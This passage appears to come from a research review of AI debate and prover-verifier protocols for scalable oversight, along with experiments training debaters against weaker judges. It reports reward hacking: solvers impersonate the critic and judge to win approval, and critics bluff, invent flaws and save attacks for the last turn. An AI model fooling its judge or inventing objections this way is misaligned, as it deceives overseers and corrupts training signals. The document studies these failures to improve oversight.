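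A model that resists a single user may still give way to a group. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy in the presence of peers by 16.4% compared with supervised fine-tuning. But models trained without peers in the prompt often lost more accuracy when peers appeared than they had before training. Only training with peers present and rewards for the final outcome combined high accuracy with robustness, and that robustness was only about as good as the base model's. Like the accuracy-only models in Abbasloo and Cheng's experiments, these models had to encounter disagreement during training to learn how to handle it.

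*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models which peers are reliable. This could supply what the model lacked in the expert example, a record of how often the speaker is right. But it also gives a misleading peer a reason to build a good record first. In earlier tests, models struggled to distinguish reliable information from misleading peers, even when they had a history with those peers.

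## Designing debate rules so that honest play can win

Most of the games described so far need an answer key. Debate is meant for questions without one, so it relies on an opponent to expose false answers. The rules have to ensure that the judge can check the evidence and that each side can find the other's errors, even when the debaters know far more than the judge.

### Narrowing a dispute until the judge can settle it

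Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the original game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and self-play trains both agents to win. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

Suppose two debaters are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but can assess each one once a debater raises it. The debate follows a single line of argument, so Alice would lose if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii, and her safest opening is therefore the best destination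 she knows.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether this holds in a given setting, but they show how it could hold for a claim that splits into parts. Suppose Alice says that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules make her split her count between two halves of the range, and Bob disputes one half:

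| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that each split adds up and that 15 isn't prime. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 splits would be enough. If Alice had given the true count each time, Bob could not have won by disputing any of the halves.

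Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A judge with limited time can answer some questions alone. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as a sudoku. With two debaters and enough turns, it can answer any question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited.

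The proof assumes optimal play, meaning both debaters always make the best possible move, however much computation that takes. In the example, Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted. This is easy below 16, but no known method could feasibly count the primes below a number hundreds of digits long. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

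### Hiding a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. *Cross-examination* counters this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that has no access to what was said later.

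They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. One example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are no prime factors below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't reliably tell which, since anyone who could do that could factor the number. The dishonest debater doesn't know either, and splitting the claims further only repeats the problem.

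Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this example because the honest side's proof is much simpler. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many such steps, a debater with a wrong answer has probably made several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

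Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, because the opposing debater can claim that it also contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge trusts such arguments, liars can win, and training will reinforce hiding errors in long arguments. If the judge rejects them, honest debaters lose whenever they need a long argument to show the truth.

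### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a flaw because he can check every step himself, which takes about as much work as producing the argument. An honest debater can therefore win with feasible computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

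People don't always agree, so in another version Alice predicts how they will judge. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. This version needs more human judgements when small errors in the estimates could change the conclusion.

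Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, found that these rules can produce a correct verdict and still let Alice steer what the judge learns about something else. The judge has to tolerate small errors in Alice's estimates, so she could rate the flaws in industry-funded studies slightly too high throughout the review, and the information these biases convey would add up over many rounds. Holland and colleagues propose a check for errors that persist across rounds, which leaves less room for this tactic but doesn't rule it out.

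The bigger drawback of these rules is the length of the argument they require. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach an answer through a short computation, while the version a person can judge is too long for the model to produce. In that case, the debaters need to be able to split a claim and examine only some of its parts, which makes obfuscation possible.

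### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the debaters split claims again, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, assigns probabilities to them. Alice chooses a subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until they reach one that a person can judge.

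Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. She can earn rewards at three points:

- At the start, she earns more the higher the probability that Bob gives to her answer.
- After each split, she earns a reward if Bob's probabilities for the parts don't fit his earlier probability for the whole, and she correctly said whether the earlier one was too high or too low.
- At the end, she earns a reward if the human verdict shows that Bob's last probability was wrong in the direction she said.

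If she gets the direction wrong, she loses points instead. Later rewards have more weight, so that Bob can't profit from an early lie.

This invented debate has one split, and the weights are 0.44 for the first reward, 0.67 for the consistency check and 1 for the human verdict. Alice claims that most of three trials show that a drug works, and in fact all three do. An honest Bob gives her claim a probability of 100%. A dishonest Bob gives it 20%, so Alice says that this is too low and splits the claim into one subclaim per trial.

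Bob now has two main options. He can admit that all three trials show a benefit, which differs from his earlier estimate by 80 percentage points and earns him a penalty of 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.53. Or he can stay consistent by giving an 80% chance that exactly two of the trials show no benefit, which means each trial has a 47% chance of showing a benefit. Alice then picks a trial and says that 47% is too low. A person reads the trial and agrees with her, so Bob's penalty is again 0.53.

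| Bob's strategy | First reward | Consistency check | Human verdict | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Lies, then admits the truth | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Lies consistently | 0.09 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Bob loses least by being honest. Now suppose Alice is lying and has split a false claim into 100 parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0% and each part 99%, which is consistent with one part being false. If Alice says 99% is too low for some part, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so she averages zero and can't profit from the hidden flaw unless she knows where it is.

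### When an honest argument is too fragile

The same defence works against an honest Alice whose argument has 100 parts that all have to be true. Bob can falsely claim that exactly one part is wrong and give each part a 99% chance of being true. Alice then earns 0.01, compared with 0.44 if Bob were honest.

To guarantee that honest play can win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a *stable* argument. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. A smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. In the three-trial example, $\rho$ is 1.5, because two of the three trials would have to be wrong to change the majority. If two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug, $\rho$ is 4, because about a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. An argument with 100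 essential steps has a $\rho$ of 100.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about debates with $d$ rounds of splitting. An honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. (This is 0.44 in the example, where $\rho=1.5$ and $d=1$.) And for any prover, there is an estimator that needs only somewhat more computation and limits the prover's average reward to about

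$$\frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

A prover that is right 70% of the time can therefore earn only about 70% of the reward an honest prover could. This limit also applies when arguments are unstable. A debater with a true answer but an unstable argument may lose, but the rules still don't reward false answers.

These guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the rules may still reward a wrong answer to a particular one. The bound on the estimator's size grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, so each split can have only a few parts. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and it constructs one using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The main theorem was originally wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

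How much this helps depends on how often the truth has a stable argument. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the theory but objected that it doesn't solve her original examples, which include honest arguments that fail if any one of many steps is wrong. She thought her human debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, but some of what a model has learned may have no such support. Irving agreed that the question needs experiments. He also said the prover and estimator must be similar models, because a much stronger prover could hide flaws from the estimator.

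A single wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a program could check formal proofs of mathematical subclaims, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Rejecting fragile arguments outright

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains stronger guarantees with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob checks whether her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of the parts. If it does, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, giving more weight to the parts that matter most, and the debate continues on that part.

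Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when in fact most don't. She must then have misrepresented at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these if he checks a paper at random. If she says that 50 of the 99 support the claim, misrepresenting one paper could be enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object that the argument is too fragile. Bob doesn't need to know which papers Alice has misrepresented in either case.

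The chance of catching a lie is at least $1/\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds of splitting. With three rounds and a $\rho$ of 4, this is 1 in 64, and about 190 debates would catch a lie at least once with 95% probability. If each split had 99 parts and only one was false, random checking would find the flaw in about one debate in a million.

Unlike the guarantees for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also prove that no other rules can do substantially better if the only way to use human judgement is to ask for verdicts. Fragile arguments therefore still take a lot of work to check. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent, which are closer to prover-verifier games.

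### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*. Both players started as Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and debated answers to reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset. The stronger models gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 served as judges in place of a human, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

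Training ran for up to 100 iterations, each with three debates per question. The estimator learned in every iteration from the squared gap between its probabilities and the stronger models' verdicts, while the prover learned by reinforcement learning in every fifth iteration. This schedule follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always faces an opponent adapted to its current strategy.

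Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its calibration error fluctuated without steadily falling. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also didn't improve steadily. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it was given the passage.

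Guan and Hou conclude that the players settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. They attribute this to a structural mismatch: the game rewards honesty, but gradient-based training can't find the honest strategy. They say the failure isn't merely a matter of scale. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The prover had at most about 20 updates in the main experiment, and its behaviour hardly changed from the starting model's. That fits uninformative play, but it also means the prover can't have learned much about exploiting its opponent. The run with 8 billion parameters took four days but lasted only 120 iterations, so it doesn't show what longer training would do.

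The experiment also changed the game. In the theory, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on verdicts about individual subclaims, which is a reasonable way to teach calibration but doesn't test the theorem's incentives. The incoherent subclaims are a simpler explanation for the failure. If a subclaim has little to do with the main claim, a correct verdict on it gives neither player useful feedback about the original answer.

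Other work suggests that debate and learning can be compatible. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes two earlier analyses of repeated debates in which the players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium. However, these analyses assume a procedure that can search the huge space of arguments for good ones, which a small language model can't do reliably. Kenton and colleagues, though, reduced reward hacking by training larger models with a simpler form of debate.

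Guan and Hou propose training in stages. Researchers would first make sure the verdicts are reliable and the subclaims coherent, then train the estimator alone until it is well calibrated. They would next train the prover against this fixed estimator, then train both together. They would test deep debates with deliberately hidden flaws only after these stages. Guan and Hou's own debates were shallow and included no such test, so their results don't show whether prover-estimator debate can overcome obfuscated arguments in practice.

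## Training debaters with reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

Researchers have not yet trained a better model with prover-estimator debate, but they have with simpler debates. In these, a judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and the verdict becomes the reward. None of the guarantees that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved apply to these debates, so researchers have to train models to find out whether honest play wins.

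### Debates about a hidden story

Most of the early experiments used questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters can read the story, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters quote. A program marks which quotes appear in the story. Each debater must defend its assigned answer, so one always argues for a wrong answer.

At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 on this task. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward was the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers. The judge was also trained, using the correct answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained without arguments stayed at about 67%. However, it wasn't clear that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, which is the goal of debate training.

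Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They didn't train any models, but sampled several arguments for each side and kept the most persuasive. With the strongest debaters, judge models chose the right answer 76% of the time and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question. When only one model argued, and it argued for the wrong answer half the time, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

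Much of this benefit may come from debaters quoting a text the judge can't see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including maths, code and science questions, without training the debaters. Judges did better with debate than with one-sided argument on all nine. But compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge couldn't see the source text. On the other tasks, it gave a weaker judge a small advantage or none.

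In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to debate questions about stories hidden from the judge. The model wrote two speeches at each turn, and preference optimisation favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side at the end of the debate. After training, the model won 82.5% of debates against its starting version, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade the same judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

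The two models also learned to quote differently. The debater's speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words as before. The lone persuader appeared to quote less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for lone persuaders was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

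Rebuttal improved the judge's accuracy surprisingly little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two one-sided cases side by side, each written by a model that never saw the opposing case. Comparing the evidence for both answers seems to account for most of the benefit of debate.

### A solver that chooses its own answer

These experiments measured whether the judge picked the right answer. They couldn't show whether debate makes a model give better answers, because the debaters never chose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues let the model solve the problem itself in their 2026 experiment.

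The policy, a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both solver and critic on competition maths problems. The frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decides only whether the solver's final answer is right. Working alone, the judge solves about two thirds of the problems. The policy starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes the judge, so a weaker model supervises a stronger one for most of training.

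The solver's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic gets the rest. Both players can reason in private first, but the critique has a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. A critic that exceeds it loses reward. A solver that gives no final answer also gets a penalty, so this game can't teach a model to abstain.

For each training example, the program picks a turn at random, keeps everything before it, samples several versions of that turn, and plays the game to the end from each one. Differences in reward then come mostly from that turn. About half of the examples train the solver, and the rest train the critic.

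Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the judge-only baseline, which has no critic, and with training on a ground-truth reward. These are the highest accuracies that each method reached on new problems:

| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%$$

of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge instead of an answer key. The gain itself is only two points, and it comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs with different settings and a single ground-truth run. The researchers put the chance that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

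After the peak, the baseline solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Under debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge kept its ability to tell them apart for much longer. This later difference is more important because the baseline's rising reward would look like progress to a developer who had no answer key to show when to stop training.

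### How the solver fooled the judge

In one of the problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, in order, over the course of a day. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many different orders could the secretary type the remaining letters?

Late in baseline training, the solver answered 128 to a problem about a secretary typing letters. The correct answer is 704. The solver had assumed that letter 9 would always be the first one typed after lunch, but the secretary might already have typed it that morning, or it might arrive after some of the others are done. Partway through its solution, the solver started writing verdicts for the other roles. It wrote that the critic "can't find flaws", although the baseline has no critic. It also wrote that the judge would find the logic clean, and the real judge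 agreed.

This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through the baseline's training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic present, the solver didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and gave an answer equal to about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no positive numbers could produce the solver's value, and the judge ruled against the solver. The judge might not have found the error alone, but it could check the critic's objection.

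Tricks that fool a judge also generalise well. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a policy to fool it on every problem.

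### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline fooled this judge even faster. Debate slowed the decline, and a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal had made no difference with the stronger judge, which was already performing well without it.

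In the debates that produced this improvement, critics invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the question, and wrote in capitals. Solvers replied in the same style. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal.

In another test, the solver's prompt told it to give a convincing wrong answer. At first it did, sometimes revealing that it was supposed to be wrong. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver ended up about as accurate as with an ordinary prompt. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to earn reward than hiding a mistake. When the prompt also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept doing so throughout training, but the solver still reached a similar peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild stress test. Training can override a prompt much more easily than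 a motive that earlier training has built into the model.

In another experiment, the solver was frozen and the answer key was used to reward the critic whenever the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well when given that task instead, so a lack of ability can't be the main obstacle. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely in response to the critic, or its votes may have been too noisy to learn from.

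### Why critics learn to bluff

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, had a less encouraging result. It used Qwen3-30B as solver and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge, on problems from the MATH dataset. The solver's accuracy rose, and debate with this judge did better than the judge-only baseline but worse than training on ground truth. In the four-turn version, however, the judge got much worse after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

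The critics learned to call solutions incomplete or inadequate, in harsh, emotive language, whether or not anything was wrong. In the four-turn version, they learned to begin by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, which left the solver with nothing to rebut, and then to declare it wrong in the last turn. The same tactics also came to work on a stronger judge, another copy of Qwen3-30B, but more slowly.

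The payoffs explain this behaviour. Here is an invented example of how often a judge might accept a solution, depending on what the critic does:

| Solution | Critic's response | Judge accepts | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Confirms it | 95% | 0.05 |
| Right | Invents a flaw | 70% | 0.30 |
| Wrong | Confirms it | 80% | 0.20 |
| Wrong | Identifies the error | 30% | 0.70 |

The critic earns more by attacking the solution, whether or not the solution is correct. When it is correct, the critic would lose by admitting so, and a failed bluff leaves it no worse off. Kenton and colleagues prompted most of their critics to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training, these critics often did. By the end, they rarely conceded and behaved just like critics prompted to argue against the solution.

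Irving and colleagues hoped that lies would be easier to refute than to tell, but the order of turns makes bluffing safer for the last speaker, because no one gets to reply. In both debate versions in the Qwen experiment, the critic spoke last.

Two differences may explain why the judge held up better in the Gemini experiment. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited its responses to 768 tokens. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it mostly practises bluffing. The Gemini critics also had to keep to word limits. In preliminary runs without those limits, they wrote at length and won on almost every problem, as the critics had in the Qwen experiment.

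The Qwen results come from one random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. Their evidence that critics learn to bluff is stronger than their evidence that debate raises accuracy.

### Whether a dishonest critic matters

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but these rates fall to 40% and 10% as the critic learns to bluff. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but they still earn 0.3 more on average than wrong ones. The Qwen experiment scored each solution relative to other attempts at the same problem, so training still favored right solutions. This reward difference disappears only if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything. That fits the preliminary Gemini runs without word limits, in which the solver's accuracy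 collapsed.

In the post that accompanies their paper, Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic can be allowed to lie, because after training developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. A solution that holds up against the critic's arguments is more likely to be right.

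This defence of the rules is reasonable but limited. The comparison doesn't fully fit the critics, because many of their objections consisted of bold text, capitals and demands that the judge rule against the solver. Such objections don't test the solution, and they reward solvers for countering their effect on the judge, which doesn't require a correct answer.

The solver and critic are also the same model, so half of its training consists of learning to win as a critic, which includes learning to make false accusations. The prompt tells the model which role it is playing, so it may make false accusations only as the critic, but neither experiment checked this in ordinary conversation. The critic's honesty also matters directly if developers want to use it after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest occasionally running a full debate on a deployed model to catch bad behaviour, but a critic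 that objects to everything would be of little help.

The paper on the Qwen experiment suggests two possible repairs. The critic could receive a large penalty when the solver exposes a false objection, or both sides could write their final statements at the same time. Another option is to let the critic concede without losing. In the table above, a critic that earned 0.4 for conceding would stop inventing flaws in correct solutions and would still report real errors. But if the solver also gained from a concession, both could gain by agreeing about everything. Preliminary Gemini runs that allowed draws did no better than the baseline.

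### When a critique helps the judge

Whether a critic is worth adding also depends on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this without training in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). A strong model solved a problem, a second copy said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, with 1 being a perfect score.

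| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
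| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

A critique clearly helped in four of the eight cases, and further rounds added almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues count five successes because they compare debate with a format in which the solver also argues at length for its solution. With gpt-oss on maths, that one-sided argument lowered the judge's score to 0.68. Debate reversed the drop but did no better than showing the judge the solution alone.

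The team's earlier paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identifies two conditions for debate to succeed. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. The gpt-oss judge failed the second condition. When it reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, and the judge summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. Where debate did help, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, the error that would train a policy to fool them.

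Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, so the drop isn't all due to deference, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the time the judge probably accepts the critic's view without checking it. This does little harm in their set-up, where the critic is free to agree and isn't trained for reward. A critic trained to win would learn to exploit the judge's deference. Julian Michael, one of Arnesen's co-authors, made a related objection in the comments, that without an adversary the method is just a more complicated grader.

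The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to predict what training would do. For each problem, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. Picking the highest-scoring solutions simulates training the solver, and picking the most damaging critiques simulates training the critic. Each problem takes about 52,500 model calls and costs around $500, so the main test covers only 28 problems.

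On coding problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, as in the judge-only baseline. Adding a critique prevented this drop. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on code and on visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Picking the strongest critiques made almost no difference compared with choosing them at random, and a critic that was prompted but not trained was enough.

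This seems to conflict with the Gemini experiment, where a frozen critic did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn too. A difference in method could explain the conflict. Reinforcement learning can produce a trick that works on every problem, which a frozen critic would keep missing, while selecting among 50 solutions to one problem can't. Arcadia's sample is also too small to detect a modest benefit from a better critic. Nobody has yet carefully compared frozen and trained critics in the same long training run.

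### Choices in a training run

A developer can test the judge before training begins. On problems with known answers, the critic should classify solutions better than the judge, and the judge should score higher with a critique than without one. If either test fails, a stronger judge will probably help more than extra rounds of debate.

A single critique is a sensible starting point. If the judge is too weak to check the critique on its own, a rebuttal is worth adding. The rebuttal also gives the solver the last word, which matters because a critic who goes last is encouraged to agree at first and attack only at the end, when the solver can't reply.

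Word limits are so far the most effective protection against a critic that wins by writing more. Khan and colleagues had already capped their debates at 900 words because judges favoured longer arguments. In the Gemini experiment, limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, though critics at 150 words were more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit can exclude the objections that matter most.

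Debate also takes longer, because two-player training needs a lower learning rate and only half of the examples train the solver. Using separate models for the two roles would stop them from interfering with each other but double the memory required. Small experiments are still affordable. A 100-step run with Qwen3-30B cost about $250.

Two simpler alternatives failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

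During training, these are the main signs of *judge hacking*, in which a player earns reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses:

- The solver's reward rises while the judge's MCC falls on a sample of problems with known answers.
- The judge rejects a growing share of correct solutions, which points to the critic. If it accepts more wrong ones, the solver is the likelier cause.
- The solver writes comments addressed to the judge, or speaks for the judge or the critic.
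- The critic almost never concedes, even when the solution is right.
- The judge's explanations get shorter and repeat one player's reasoning.

A win rate can hold steady while both players are still changing, if they change at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by having each player face earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic stopped improving about 25% of the way through training and the solver about 40%, and they found no sign that the players kept returning to earlier strategies.

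### Tasks without an answer key

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers. On the open-ended tasks that debate is meant for, the evidence is thin.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas. Its reward comes from a panel of models that imitates a peer-review committee, in which analysts challenge each other's assessments before an evaluator passes or fails the idea. On a test set, 15% of a single judge's passes were unjustified, while none of the panel's were. The debate takes place among the judges, so the policy never practises attacking an opponent. But the test used a fixed set of examples, and the Gemini judge was also fairly good at first. For training, the panel must stay accurate after a policy has made thousands of attempts to earn a pass, which the test does not measure.

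*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic alongside a model that writes free-form text, and an external validator checks the critic's objections. This training made the text more factually accurate with less checking than earlier methods needed, and also improved code. The validator removes much of the reward for bluffing, because an invented flaw fails the check. The method works only where something can settle the objection, such as a reference text or a program that runs the code, and there is no such test for whether an essay is shallow or an experiment badly motivated.

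For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and evaluating the result with a stronger judge not used in training. This would show whether the policy had learned tricks specific to the weak judge, but it would not reveal mistakes that both judges make. Models from the same family may share many such mistakes.

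## Training a prover whose answers a small verifier can check

In a prover-verifier game, the model that answers the question (the *prover*) learns to write solutions that a much weaker model (the *verifier*) can check by itself. In a debate, by contrast, a critic points out errors that the judge might miss. The aim is for the verifier to accept the prover's correct solutions (*completeness*) and to reject every wrong solution, whichever prover wrote it (*soundness*).

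### Why the verifier commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, regardless of the truth. This acceptance payoff makes cheap talk worthless, but here the verifier can check the prover's message against the problem.

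In one task, a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares contains a plus sign in one of the two colours. The verifier has to determine whether the plus is blue but can look at only part of the grid. The prover sees the whole grid and sends coordinates. After training, the prover sends the location of the blue plus if there is one. Otherwise it sends the location of the patch that most resembles one, and the verifier looks there and answers no.

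The game works only if the verifier commits to a way of checking before the prover chooses its strategy. If the prover chooses first, the verifier can adapt to any information in the messages, so the prover does best to send messages that contain none. When the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, the prover does best to supply real evidence wherever it exists. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound ones.

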